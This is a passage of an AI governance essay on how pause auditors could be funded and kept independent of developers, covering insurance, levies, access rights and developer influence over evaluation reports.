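Most current proposals for AI look more like Gujarat's old system. LawAI opposes letting developers hire their own verifiers and would prefer compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own capital if they misjudge a developer. That makes sense for accidents but fits a pause less well, because a secret run that has not yet hurt anyone costs the insurer nothing. A levy on all developers, paid into a fund for auditors whom the regulator assigns, would be closer to what worked in Gujarat.

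Changing who pays would not remove all of the developer's influence. Many evaluators are nonprofits funded partly by donations, but they still need developers to give them access. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the independence standard adopted by a group of evaluators cannot stop a developer from using future access to influence current findings, and that its employment checks miss pending job offers. Developers have also wanted a say over what evaluators publish. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters investigation, Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts to reports as necessary to protect confidential information.

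An audit report could reveal training methods to competitors, but a pause auditor could avoid most of that risk by sending the full report to the regulator and publishing only whether the certificates matched the records. The law would also have to give the assigned auditor a right of access that the developer could not withdraw. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on this kind of assessment, so the same evaluators will repeatedly assess the same few developers, and auditors who expect to need an invitation back have a reason to be lenient.
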